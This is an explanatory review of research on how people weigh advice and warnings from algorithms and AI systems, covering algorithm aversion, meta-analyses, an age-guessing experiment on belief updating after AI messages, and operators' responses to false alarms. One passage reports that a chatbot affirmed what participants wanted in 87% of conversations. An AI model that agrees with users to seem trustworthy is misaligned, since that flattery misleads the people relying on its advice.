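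The extra weight given to algorithms also faded among professionals. Logg and colleagues gave 70 people who worked in US national security and 301 members of the public the same four questions. One was the photograph again, and the others were forecasts about electric-car deliveries, sanctions over a cyberattack and the timing of Brexit. The public gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, while the professionals gave little weight to either. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's, though that comparison rests on only three events. *Advice taking in medical decision making* (Kostopoulou, 2026) reports that clinicians also often rely on their own judgment over statistical algorithms.

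### Losing faith after a mistake

Logg and colleagues' participants didn't know how well the algorithm had done in the past. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested what happens when people do know. In the study, 361 people played an admissions officer and used information from MBA students' applications to predict how well the students had done. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information.

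The researchers first divided participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the right answers. Another saw 15 of the model's forecasts along with the right answers, a third did both, and the fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students.

People who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to choose it, even though its forecasts were better than theirs. On average, they would have earned $1.78 by relying on the model and $1.38 by relying on themselves. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model was 3.04 among people with no practice and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's forecasts. Seeing their own errors had no clear effect on people's confidence in themselves.

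Four further studies varied the set-up:

- In Study 2, all 206 participants saw both sets of forecasts, and the researchers varied how they paid for accuracy. The aversion appeared under every payment scheme, and was strongest when a forecast only had to be within 20 percentiles of the truth.
- Studies 3a and 3b, with 410 and 1,036 people, used a different task, which was to rank US states by their number of departing airline passengers. People's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, but seeing the model perform still put them off it.
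- In Study 4, 354 people chose between the model and another person's forecasts. Seeing the model err had the same effect, so people weren't only defending their own ability.

Of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. Even these participants were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform. This difference could have been due to chance in Study 3a, but it was clear in the larger repeat of the study.

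Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. High expectations may be part of the reason. In Study 3b, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it managed only six. Those who had watched the model expected about 15. They were right to expect less of it, but they misjudged how it compared with them, because their own forecasts were even worse.

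But expectations can't fully explain people's choices. With practice, participants also halved their predictions of how many states they themselves would get exactly right, from about 17 to 8. And most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

### How both results can be true

The two sets of experiments are consistent. Logg and colleagues tested people who had no evidence of the algorithm's errors. In Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, people without such evidence were also more confident in the model than in the human. The aversion appeared after people had seen the model's results.

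The outcome measures differ too. Weight of advice can take any value between 0 and 1, while the choice of a forecaster is all or nothing. A person might give an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.45 and a stranger's 0.30. She appreciates the algorithm by Logg and colleagues' measure, but she still trusts herself more than either. If she had to pick one estimate, she might well pick her own, and an experimenter who recorded only that choice could call her averse to algorithms.

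In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (2021), Bogert, Schecter and Watson ran three judge-advisor experiments in which a total of 1,500 people estimated the size of crowds in photographs. The advice came either from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or from the average guess of 5,000 people. It was always the correct number in the first two experiments, but the third included errors.

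In Bogert and colleagues' first experiment, participants gave the algorithm's advice about 0.11 more weight than the crowd's on easy photographs and about 0.15 more on hard ones. In their second, where each participant received both kinds of advice, participants gave the algorithm more weight only on the hard photographs. Logg and colleagues had found no link between perceived difficulty and reliance on advice in their first experiment, but Bogert and colleagues varied the difficulty deliberately.

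In the third experiment, half of the advice was double the true number. People gave the crowd's advice about 11 points less weight when it was bad, and the algorithm's more than 14 points less. Dietvorst and colleagues would predict the larger drop for the algorithm, but people still gave its bad advice somewhat more weight than the crowd's.

### What people think machines are good at

Reactions also depend on the task. According to *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), participants in an earlier study by Castelo and colleagues trusted humans more than algorithms in 77% of the tasks they rated. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants thought the model was better at weighing information consistently and avoiding obvious mistakes, but that people were better at learning from mistakes, improving with practice and spotting promising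 candidates others had overlooked.

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation*, tried to reduce such beliefs to two questions, whether people think AI is more capable than humans at the task and whether they think the task requires treating someone as an individual. They analysed 442 results from 163 studies, measuring the preference for AI as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. They found appreciation (d = 0.27) when people saw AI as more capable and individual treatment as unnecessary, and aversion (d = −0.50) in all other cases combined.

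The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation* breaks the results down further. These figures leave out eight outliers, and the last column shows the range where the results of about 80% of new studies should fall.

| How people see the task | Average d | Expected range |
|---|---|---|
| AI more capable, individual treatment unnecessary | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| AI more capable, individual treatment needed | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
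| AI less capable, individual treatment needed | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| AI less capable, individual treatment unnecessary | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

Checking a pile of invoices for fraud probably belongs in the top row, and a diagnosis may belong in the second if patients feel their case is unusual. But the ranges are wide, so even in the top row, a new study could easily find a slight preference for people. Qin and colleagues also sorted the tasks by how analytical or emotional they were, but this did not predict when people would prefer AI.

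*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle and colleagues, 2025) analysed 440 results from 76,142 people and found mild aversion to AI on average (d = −0.21). Robots provoked the most negative reactions. The aversion shrank from −0.42 in studies published between 2015 and 2019 to −0.12 in those from 2020 onward, and it was smaller in more realistic studies. About four in five of the comparisons were between AI and a human expert, and these averaged −0.27. The average for comparisons with non-experts was almost exactly zero.

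This helps explain why the average can be −0.21 despite Logg and colleagues' findings. They compared an algorithm with ordinary participants, and they note that people may prefer a human expert to either. For a hospital or a bank, the expert is often the more realistic comparison.

The type of response may also matter. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation in people's stated attitudes than in their behaviour. Similarly, in a meta-analysis summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, people generally preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but had no clear preference when they only judged its content. Zehnle and colleagues, however, found no reliable difference between behaviour and other responses. In an experiment in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, participants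 took longer to accept an algorithm's advice than a person's, but agreed with both equally often.

### Advice from language models

Most of this research used a number or a short description attributed to "an algorithm", but a chatbot can also argue for its advice and respond to objections. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people decide how to split a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some didn't discuss it with anyone. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisors.

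Participants rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy than human advisors (d = 0.92) and its advice as more convincing (d = 0.91). The chatbot also wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 from human advisors. But average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

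This result doesn't show that people gave both advisors equal weight. When the advisors suggested an amount, the averages were almost identical, £36.70 from the chatbot and £35.90 from people, so even a large difference in weight would have had little effect. The chatbot also affirmed what the participant wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors, and an advisor who agrees with you can seem very trustworthy without changing your mind.

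In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, MBA students and ethics experts rated ethical advice from language models as highly as a human expert's. But people may rate advice highly without following it.

In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) directly measured how much weight people gave to advice in an online game. The 69 players forecast figures for a city and received numerical advice under different labels. When they saw advice from both a personal AI assistant and a company's AI system, they gave their own first estimate only about a third of the weight. That figure doesn't show whether two human advisors would have moved them as far. When getting the personal AI's advice took an extra step, some people didn't seek it.

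### Is the extra weight too much?

Someone who gives an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's may still be giving it too little. Logg and colleagues tested this in the experiment with 671 people because they could work out how much weight each source deserved. One random participant is about as accurate as the judge, so that participant's advice should have received a weight of 0.5. The algorithm's advice combined 314 people's estimates, so it should have received a weight close to 1.

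| Source | Weight it deserved | Weight people gave | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One other participant | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Algorithm using 314 estimates | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

People showed algorithm appreciation, but they still underweighted the algorithm's advice, and by more than they underweighted the person's. A preference for algorithms over people therefore doesn't alone show that people overweight algorithms.

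Few studies allow such a check. For 275 of their 440 results, Zehnle and colleagues recorded no information on whether the AI performed better or worse than the human. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that weight of advice describes how much people rely on a source, and that measuring whether they rely on it appropriately is harder. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance more strictly, requiring that people can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference.

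By that standard, following a good system more often does not necessarily mean better judgment. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Between two conditions, the share of correct advice people followed rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, but the share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. If overriding wrong advice always produced the right answer, people's accuracy rose from about 62% to 67%. They improved by agreeing more often, without getting better at spotting errors, and would have reached 75% by always agreeing.

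People do respond to accuracy when they know it. *The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information* (Cillo, Sessa and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from algorithms, human experts and systems that combined the two. When participants were told how accurate each source was, they used the more accurate sources more, whichever type they were. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people judged from photographs whether someone was over 21, and those who thought the AI was 10 points more accurate gave it about 0.03 more weight.

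However, the adjustment may be much too small. In Bailey and colleagues' data, people gave advice an average weight of 32% when the advisor sounded poor and 48% when the advisor sounded good, but the weight advice deserves can be anywhere from near 0% to near 100%. People who give almost every source a weight between a third and a half will underweight the good ones and overweight the bad ones, much as the card players treated all evidence as moderately strong.

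Suppose an assistant's typical error is three times the clerk's, so its advice deserves a weight of 0.1. If she gives it 0.32, the average weight people give poor-sounding advisors, her typical error will be about 18% larger than if she had ignored it. She would be overweighting the machine even if she gave a human advisor the same weight.

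## How far does an AI flag move people's beliefs?

Unlike the advice in most of those experiments, flags usually come without a number. When a bank's system marks a payment as suspicious, the person who reads the flag has to work out what to believe. To see what people do with such a message, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), collected 60,252 pairs of beliefs, each made up of one belief from before an AI's message and one from after it. ("DGP" is short for data-generating process, here the way the AI arrives at its messages.)

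Most of the time, people didn't change their answer. On average, though, the message moved people who had been confident of the opposite much further than Bayes' rule would, and moved people who had been unsure much less than the rule would.

### Guessing ages from photographs

The participants were 377 US residents on Prolific, who each looked at 160 photographs of faces. Each photograph took three steps:

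1. The participant used a slider to give the probability, from 0 to 100%, that the person was over 21 when the photograph was taken.
2. A pop-up from an "AI Assistant" appeared, with either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21".
3. The participant could change her answer or leave it. The pop-up reminded her that she didn't have to change it.

Half of the people in the photographs were over 21, but the researchers didn't tell participants this, or whether any of their answers were right.

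The messages came from a model that estimates ages from faces and gives each possible age a score. The researchers added up the scores for all ages over 21, and the pop-up showed "More likely Over 21" whenever the total was above 50%, so totals of 51% and 99% produced the same message. The messages were right for 76% of the photographs, while participants' first answers were on the right side of 50% 62% of the time.

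Each participant earned $6 for finishing and could win another $6. The computer picked one photograph at random, then picked either the first or the second answer to it. The more accurate that answer was, the better the chance of the bonus. In the standard form of this payment rule, the chance of winning is one minus the squared error, so it is best to answer honestly. Someone who thinks a person is 70% likely to be over 21 has a 79% chance of the bonus if she answers 70%, but only 70% if she answers 100%. The researchers told participants that honest answers would maximise their chances but didn't show them the formula, because earlier work had found that detailed explanations can make people answer less truthfully.

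One group of 189 people learned nothing about the AI. The other 188 learned that it was right about 76% of the time, that this was better than most people but worse than the very best, and that it used only the photograph. According to the paper's main text, each pop-up also told this group that the AI gave the correct message for 83% of people over 21 and 70% of people under 21. A screenshot in the appendix instead gives the chance that the person is over 21 as 73% after an "Over 21" message and 20% after an "Under 21" message. Both pairs describe the same AI, but only the first gives the likelihood ratio directly.

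### Too much weight and too little

The AI showed "Over 21" for 83% of people who were over 21 and for 30% of people who weren't, so this message had a likelihood ratio of about 2.8. It showed "Under 21" for 70% of people who weren't over 21 and for 17% of people who were, a ratio of about 4.1.

In the experiment, participants who initially put the chance that someone was over 21 at 10% or lower gave an average estimate of 2.5%. After they saw the message "More likely Over 21", their average rose to 32%. Under Bayes' rule, the message's likelihood ratio of 2.8 should raise a 2.5% estimate to only about 7%, because the odds go from 1:39 to 2.8:39. A rise to 32% would require a likelihood ratio of about 18.

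Someone who starts at 45% should end up at about 69% after the same message, but people who started between 40% and 50% rose by only 8 points, as if the ratio were about 1.4.

| First belief in "over 21" | Message | Belief by Bayes' rule | Average final belief | True likelihood ratio | Ratio people acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over 21 | 7% | 32% | 2.8 | 18 |
| 45% | Over 21 | 69% | 53% | 2.8 | 1.4 |
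| 55% | Under 21 | 23% | 47% | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| 97.6% | Under 21 | 91% | 78% | 4.1 | 12 |

The two middle rows are based on the assumption that people in each ten-point band started at its midpoint. The last two columns are calculated from the published averages and rates.

People also gave almost no weight to a message that agreed with them. Someone who starts at 70% and then sees "More likely Over 21" should go up to about 87%, because two sources that agree are better evidence than one. But participants who started above about 62% didn't move on average. The same was true of participants who started below about 31% and saw "More likely Under 21".

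### Were the confident people wrong to move so far?

These comparisons assume that people's first answers reflected their true accuracy, but confident answers were probably wrong more often than people thought. Answers between 96 and 100% were the most common, at 14% of the total. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, had earlier asked 732 other people about the same 160 faces. When working alone, 79.5% of people were overconfident, and confidence exceeded accuracy by an average of 10.6 points.

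A participant who suspected this about herself could reasonably take a contradicting message as a sign that she had misjudged the face. If one in seven of the people she rated around 2.5% likely to be over 21 really were over 21, the right belief after the message would be 32%, which is where participants ended up. They would still have given the message too much weight relative to their stated beliefs, but their final answer would be accurate. Caplin and colleagues' figure is an average over all answers, so it doesn't show whether the most confident ones were wrong this often.

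Overconfidence can't explain the small changes near the middle, since a belief of 45% is already close to even. Doubts about the AI can't fully explain them either, because participants in a survey at the end thought on average that it had been right 67 or 68% of the time. If an AI is right 67% of the time for both age groups, its likelihood ratio is about 2, which should move someone from 45% to 62%. The underweighting near the middle is therefore the better-supported half of the finding. It also fits the overall results. Participants' final answers were on the right side of 50% about 66% of the time, up from 62%, and the AI was more accurate than 91% of participants were in their final answers.

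### Most answers didn't change

In 78.6% of cases, the second answer was exactly the same as the first. Of the 377 participants, 32 never changed an answer, and another 302 changed some answers but fewer than half.

People changed only 21.4% of their answers, but those changes were large on average. The average change over all answers was 7.8 points, which works out to about 36 points per changed answer.

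This makes the averages in the table hard to interpret. The average could rise from 2.5% to 32% because everyone moved by about 29 points, or because three in five people jumped to 50% and the rest didn't move, in which case nobody would hold the average belief.

Some participants who didn't change their answers may have been clicking through. Kovach and colleagues found that when the message confirmed an extreme belief and participants left it unchanged, they spent a median of 2 seconds on the second answer. The researchers take this as a sign that people were making a decision, though 2 seconds isn't much longer than it takes to close a pop-up. People also left answers unchanged much more often when the message agreed with them, which random clicking wouldn't produce.

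### Which Bayesian answer is the right one?

The group that learned nothing about the AI had no rates to put into Bayes' rule. If participants may assume anything about how the AI chooses its messages, almost any change of belief is correct under some assumption. The exceptions are beliefs of exactly 0% or 100%, which Bayes' rule never changes. Kovach and colleagues point out that people often moved a long way from these extremes. But someone who sets a slider to 0% may only mean "very unlikely", so this is weak evidence that people were breaking the rule.

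The group that was given the rates had a subtler problem. The figures of 83% and 30% cover all the faces together, but the participant and the AI have both already seen the particular face she is judging. She needs to know how often the message appears for faces that look like this one, because she and the AI may both misjudge the same kind of face, such as a teenager with a beard.

There was some overlap of this kind. The AI and the participants' first answers agreed 62.5% of the time, while independent mistakes would have produced agreement about 56% of the time. The following made-up rates are consistent with the published totals:

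| How old the face looks to the participant | "Over 21" shown when the person is over 21 | "Over 21" shown when the person is under 21 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 21 | 76% | 24% | 3.2 |
| Over 21 | 87% | 40% | 2.2 |

With these rates, a message that contradicts the participant should get a little more weight than 2.8, and one that agrees with her should get a little less. People erred in this direction, but a ratio of 3.2 would raise a belief of 2.5% only to about 8%, far below 32%.

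Kovach and colleagues tried a similar correction by estimating the AI's rates separately for different first beliefs. It hardly helped Bayes' rule predict what participants did. The average squared prediction error fell from 0.055 to 0.053. A much simpler rule that doesn't use the AI's rates had an error of 0.034.

### Moving to the nearest belief that agrees

Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2025) developed the idea behind that simpler rule in *Inertial Updating with General Information*. They argue that someone who gets a report from a black box can't be expected to have worked out in advance how likely every possible report was. But she can still treat the report as a condition her belief should meet, and change her belief as little as possible to meet it.

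For example, if A and B are the only two scenarios, the report "Scenario A is at least twice as likely as scenario B" requires a belief in A of at least two thirds. Someone who already puts A at 80% would not need to change their belief. Someone at 40% would move to 67%, the nearest belief consistent with the report.

In the age experiment, "More likely Over 21" is consistent with any belief from 50 to 100% that the person is over 21. A participant at 70% can keep her belief, while one at 2.5% has to move to 50% to agree. Using the weighted version of the rule, in which people move only part of the way, Kovach and colleagues estimated that they moved 56% of that distance. A participant who starts at 2.5% therefore ends at 29%, and one who starts at 45% ends at 48% because she was only 5 points from 50%.

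This explains why the people who disagree most change their beliefs the most. They have the furthest to go before they agree. Under Bayes' rule, by contrast, beliefs near 50% move the most in percentage points, and confident beliefs move little.

A more flexible version of the model lets people set their own threshold for "more likely". It fits best if they take "More likely Over 21" as a claim that the chance is at least 68%, and move their estimates 41% of the way to that figure.

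Kovach and colleagues compared these rules with two others. One is a distorted form of Bayes' rule, which can give both the first belief and the message less than full weight and allows a general lean toward answering "over 21". Its best fit was

**log final odds = 0.78 × log first odds + 0.51 × log likelihood ratio + 0.14**

The other is the Contraction Rule, which Ke, Wu and Zhao proposed in 2024. Under this rule, each message has a fixed target, and people move a fixed fraction of the way toward it. For "More likely Over 21", the best fit had people moving 30% of the way toward 85%.

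The next table shows where each rule puts someone who sees "More likely Over 21", calculated from those estimates.

| Rule | From 2.5% | From 45% | From 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 7% | 69% | 98% |
| Distorted Bayes' rule | 10% | 62% | 95% |
| Contraction Rule | 27% | 57% | 92% |
| Nearest agreeing belief | 29% | 48% | 95% |
| Nearest agreeing belief, own threshold | 29% | 54% | 95% |
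| Participants' average | 32% | 53% | almost no change |

The distorted Bayes' rule predicts too small a change from 2.5% and too large a change from 45%. The shrinkage model that fits the card experiments has the same problem because it assumes people treat a ratio of 2.8 as about 2.4, whatever they believed beforehand. The Contraction Rule fits the first two columns well, but it implies that someone who is 95% sure becomes less sure when the AI agrees with her.

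Kovach and colleagues also measured how much of the predictable variation in final beliefs each rule captured. The distorted Bayes' rule captured 42%. The Contraction Rule, with four fitted numbers, and the basic nearest-belief rule, with one, both captured about 91%. Letting thresholds vary between people raised the figure to 95%.

Two of the three researchers who ran the experiment had helped develop the nearest-belief rule. Before collecting data, they registered their plan to compare it with distorted versions of Bayes' rule, which limits their freedom to choose a favorable test, but they added the Contraction Rule afterwards. The rule also describes the average better than it describes each person. The distorted Bayes' rule fit 38% of participants better than the own-threshold version did.

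A good fit doesn't show that people were looking for the nearest belief that agreed with the message. Someone surprised by a message that contradicts her may conclude that she has no idea, which also puts her at 50%. To separate these explanations, Kovach and colleagues suggest varying the wording, or showing the message only when the AI's own probability is well above 50%. If people are trying to agree with the message, the stronger claim should move them past 50%.

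### Stating the AI's accuracy made little difference

The two groups responded to the messages in nearly the same way. Both left 78.6% of their answers unchanged, and both were about 66% accurate in their final answers.

The information slightly improved people's beliefs about the AI. The informed group thought "Over 21" messages were right 71% of the time, closer to the true figure of 73% than the other group's 65%. But the informed group's average estimate of overall accuracy was 68%, only one point higher than the other group's, even though the instructions gave them the correct figure of 76%.

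Kovach and colleagues suggest that the information corrected little because people who learned nothing about the AI already had a roughly accurate idea of it. Accuracy figures may matter more when people badly misjudge a system. *Algorithmic versus Human Advice* (You, Yang and Li, 2022) reports five experiments on numerical advice, in which how much more an algorithm influenced people than a human advisor did depended on whether and how they saw the algorithm's past performance.

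Overall accuracy also doesn't show a participant which messages to trust. She may know that the AI is right 76% of the time but not whether it is right about the face in front of her.

### The same weight in every case

When advice is a number, such as "60%", only one belief agrees with it, so the nearest-belief rule predicts that people will always move the same fraction of the way toward the advice. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) found something close to this in a different task and called it naïve advice weighting. People average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using roughly the same weights whether or not they have information the algorithm lacks.

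Suppose an algorithm predicts that a shop will sell 100 fans next week. The manager expects 140 because she knows the competitor next door has just closed, and the algorithm has no data on this. If her information is good, she should stick with 140. A month later the algorithm predicts 100 again and she again guesses 140, but without any special reason, so she should go with 100. If she always averages the two numbers, she will answer 120 both times, which is 20 too low in the first case and 20 too high in the second.

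In Balakrishnan and colleagues' first experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. Giving the algorithm's predictions the same weight for every product increased participants' errors by 20 to 61%. In the second experiment, participants could see which features the algorithm used, and their errors fell by 25% even though its inner workings stayed hidden. The third experiment was designed to stop participants from averaging their predictions with the algorithm's and have them depart from its prediction only because of their private information. This reduced errors by 34%.

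The age experiment doesn't test this directly, because the AI and the participants had the same photograph, but it shows a similar lack of discrimination. For a given first belief, people responded in much the same way whether the message was right or wrong, and whether the photograph was one that people generally judged accurately or inaccurately.

Office workers often have information the AI lacks. If a clerk has already phoned a supplier to confirm its new bank details, she can discount an AI flag on those details. But if she gives every flag the same weight, this one will raise her suspicion as much as if she had never called.

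### What the reader has to fill in

When a message gives no probability, the clerk has to guess how confident the system is, how often it gives the same message when nothing is wrong, how common the problem is, and how much of the system's information she already has. She may also attach her own meaning to the words. Participants acted as if "More likely Over 21" meant a chance of at least 68%, though the AI showed the message for anything above 50%.

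The person who sees the flag also has to judge her own reliability. In Caplin and colleagues' experiment, people who judged their own ability more accurately gained more from the AI than equally able people who judged it less accurately. Overconfident people lost more on the photographs where the AI was right, presumably because they overrode it, and underconfident people lost more where it was wrong.

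Adding a probability would fill the first gap, but nobody in Kovach and colleagues' experiment saw one, so we can't tell from the results how much of the pattern came from leaving it out. Caplin and colleagues used the same faces and the same underlying model, but showed the AI's estimate as a percentage. Accuracy rose by 6.9 points, compared with 4.4 points in Kovach and colleagues' later experiment. The percentage may have helped, but Caplin and colleagues' participants saw the AI's estimate before giving any answer of their own, which could also explain the difference. Even with the percentage, 68% of them did worse than they would have by copying the AI.

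Showing percentages may not change the overall pattern much either. Kovach and colleagues re-analysed data from radiologists who had seen an AI's probabilities and found that confident predictions moved the radiologists most when those predictions contradicted an extreme belief. These radiologists also gave the AI too little weight overall.

The missing information matters most when the condition is rare. Suppose a clerk starts from a base rate of 1%, reads "flagged for fraud" as "probably fraud", and moves 56% of the way from 1% to 50%, as the nearest-belief rule predicts. She ends up at 28%. If the flag came from the first invoice assistant, the correct figure is 14%, so her estimate is double what it should be. If it came from the second, the correct figure is 1.2%, so her estimate is more than twenty times too high. The two flags look identical, so she can't tell which mistake she is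 making.

Nobody has shown that clerks misread flags this way, and Kovach and colleagues' participants faced an easier problem. Their AI's "Over 21" messages were right 73% of the time and its "Under 21" messages 80% of the time, so "more likely" was a fair description. "Probably fraud" is a misreading of a flag that is wrong six times out of seven, and knowing how to apply Bayes' rule won't help a clerk who starts from that misreading.

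## How do people respond when most warnings are false?

A clerk who sees her first fraud flag may read it as "probably fraud". After checking a few hundred, she knows that most flagged invoices are fine. Psychologists and engineers have studied people in her position for decades, mostly with simulated alarms in cockpits, cars and control rooms. When people learn whether each warning was true, they usually respond less to warning systems that are often wrong, and some stop responding at all. After many false warnings, the bigger danger is usually that people will ignore a true one.

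### Why designers accept so many false alarms

Like the company with its invoices, designers of safety alarms usually accept many false alarms to avoid missing a serious danger. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, call this the fail-safe approach. It can add many false alarms for each extra danger caught.

Suppose a system gives each of 100,000 flights a risk score, and 100 of those flights are heading for a collision. The scores of dangerous and safe flights follow two bell curves whose centres are three standard deviations apart, which makes this a very good detector. The table shows the results of three possible cut-offs.

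| Share of dangers caught | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 135 | 27% |
| 90% | 90 | about 4,300 | 2% |
| 98% | 98 | about 17,200 | 0.6% |

Catching the last eight dangers adds almost 13,000 false alarms. But even at the strictest setting, which misses half the dangers, nearly three in four alarms are false. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) describes the same problem in real detectors.

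Warnings also have to come early enough to be useful. An aircraft alarm that sounded just before a collision could be right every time, but the pilot would have little time to react. An earlier alarm has to predict where both aircraft will go. *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations* (Colcombe, 2006) explains that a shift in the wind or a change of course can make that prediction wrong.

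### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use warning systems, distinguishes compliance, which is acting when the system warns, from reliance, which is relaxing when it stays silent. A pilot complies with a collision alarm when she turns because it sounds, and relies on it when she reads a chart because it is silent.

False alarms mainly reduce compliance. People learn that an alarm may mean nothing, so they respond slowly to real dangers or don't respond at all. Misses reduce reliance, because people learn that there may be danger even when no alarm sounds. They then keep checking the instruments themselves, so they may catch what the system misses, but their other work suffers. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled earlier studies and found that compliance rose with the proportion of alarms that were correct, and reliance with how often silence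 was correct.

But in several studies, false alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance, while misses reduced only reliance. To study this, Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, had 72 students search blurry pictures for the number 3 with help from a cueing system. For a small penalty, the students could look at a picture again before answering. When the researchers described the task as cancer screening, students whose system gave many false alarms often looked again, whether or not it had reported a 3. When the researchers described the task as sorting tissue, students with the same system looked again much less.

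False alarms may not be the whole reason. Even when "target" and "no target" reports were both right 80% of the time, students double-checked "no target" more often. They may have been more afraid of missing a target than of raising a false alarm.

Researchers also disagree about whether false alarms or misses do more harm overall. In Colcombe's experiments with a cockpit traffic display, systems with more false alarms made people worse at the tracking and memory tasks they were doing at the same time. But *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports that a system with four false alarms for every miss improved people's accuracy and their other work, and that systems prone to misses hurt performance.

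### Answering only some of the alarms

Getty and colleagues tested how precision affects the speed of people's responses to warnings. Participants did a tracking task while waiting for warnings and were paid for both good tracking and fast responses. They responded quickly when precision was high and mostly slowly when it was low. At intermediate precision, responses were either fast or slow, with few in between. According to Manzey and colleagues, quick responses predominated at a precision of 39% or higher, even though about three in five warnings were false at the low end of that range, and the clear shift to slow responses came at 25%. Getty and colleagues judged these strategies to be essentially optimal given the payments.

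People tend to answer alarms about as often as the alarms are true, which psychologists call probability matching. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) tested alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of participants matched, and about 10% answered all of the alarms or none.

Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, answering all of them is right 75% of the time, while answering a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). If only 25% are true, ignoring them all is right 75% of the time, and matching is again right 62.5%. When a miss is much worse than a false alarm, it can be best to answer every alarm even if most are false, but random matching still makes no sense.

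Manzey and colleagues studied these strategies in four experiments with a total of 256 students, who ran a simulated chemical plant. About six containers a minute went through a quality check, and a red light marked the ones the system classified as faulty. Participants had five seconds to send a container back or let it pass, while doing mental arithmetic to order supplies. They earned two points for each correct decision about a container and lost two for each wrong one.

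Everyone had the same detector, which caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones, so every alarm was equally strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 2. The researchers varied the detector's precision from 10% to 90% by changing the share of containers that were faulty, and people's responses differed because of this base rate.

The 56 students in the first experiment had no way to check an alarm. By the second half of the test, those whose alarms were true 10% of the time answered only about 16% of them, while those whose alarms were true 70% or 90% of the time answered nearly all. Of the 35 people whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, another 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all. The people who ignored more than 90% showed the cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms lead people to ignore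 later ones, including true ones.

The 16 people who answered some of the alarms tended to answer more than matching would suggest. At 10% precision they answered 20% of alarms, and at 50% precision they answered 66%. Their estimates of the system's accuracy after training were mostly close, and the researchers then showed them the true figures, so they weren't misjudging the system. Manzey and colleagues think they were reluctant to ignore an alarm, even one that was probably false.

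### When people can check

In the second experiment, 80 students could open an image that always showed whether a container was faulty, but checking took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't order supplies. Being able to check nearly eliminated the cry-wolf effect. Checking became the most common response to alarms at every precision from 10% to 70%. In the groups with 10% and 30% precision, only two people ignored more than half of their alarms in the second half of the test.

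As a result, people made better decisions about alarms when more of them were false. They were right about 98% of alarms when 10% were true, but only 82% when 70% were true and they more often acted without looking.

They may have checked too much, though. At 10% precision, ignoring an alarm earns 1.6 points on average and checking it earns 2, a gain of 0.4. In the first experiment, people with low-precision alarms completed about 75 orders in 13 minutes at 1.5 points each, so they earned a little over 1 point in eight seconds of ordering. By this rough estimate, a check was worth the time at 50% precision but not at 10%.

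People were also more willing to risk a false alarm than a miss. At 90% precision, many acted on alarms without checking, which gave them a 10% chance of being wrong. At 10% precision, ignoring an alarm carried the same 10% risk, but most people checked instead, even though the penalty for either error was two points. The story about a chemical plant may have made misses seem worse.

Making checks harder reduced checking only slightly in the third experiment, where 60 students needed about 14 seconds per check. But when another 60 students had a third task to do, the cry-wolf effect partly returned. The 12 students at 10% precision ignored most alarms, and three of them ignored more than 90%. At 30% precision, checking was still the most common response.

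Manzey and colleagues recommend not leaving operators to decide whether to respond when nobody can check an alarm and a miss would be disastrous. Airline pilots, for example, usually must respond to every warning from the collision-avoidance system. The researchers also mention using an alarm with several levels to show how likely the danger is.

### When is a poor aid worse than none?

Wickens and Dixon (2007) used 20 studies to estimate how reliable an aid must be before it helps. They put the threshold at 0.70, below which people tended to do worse with the aid than without it.

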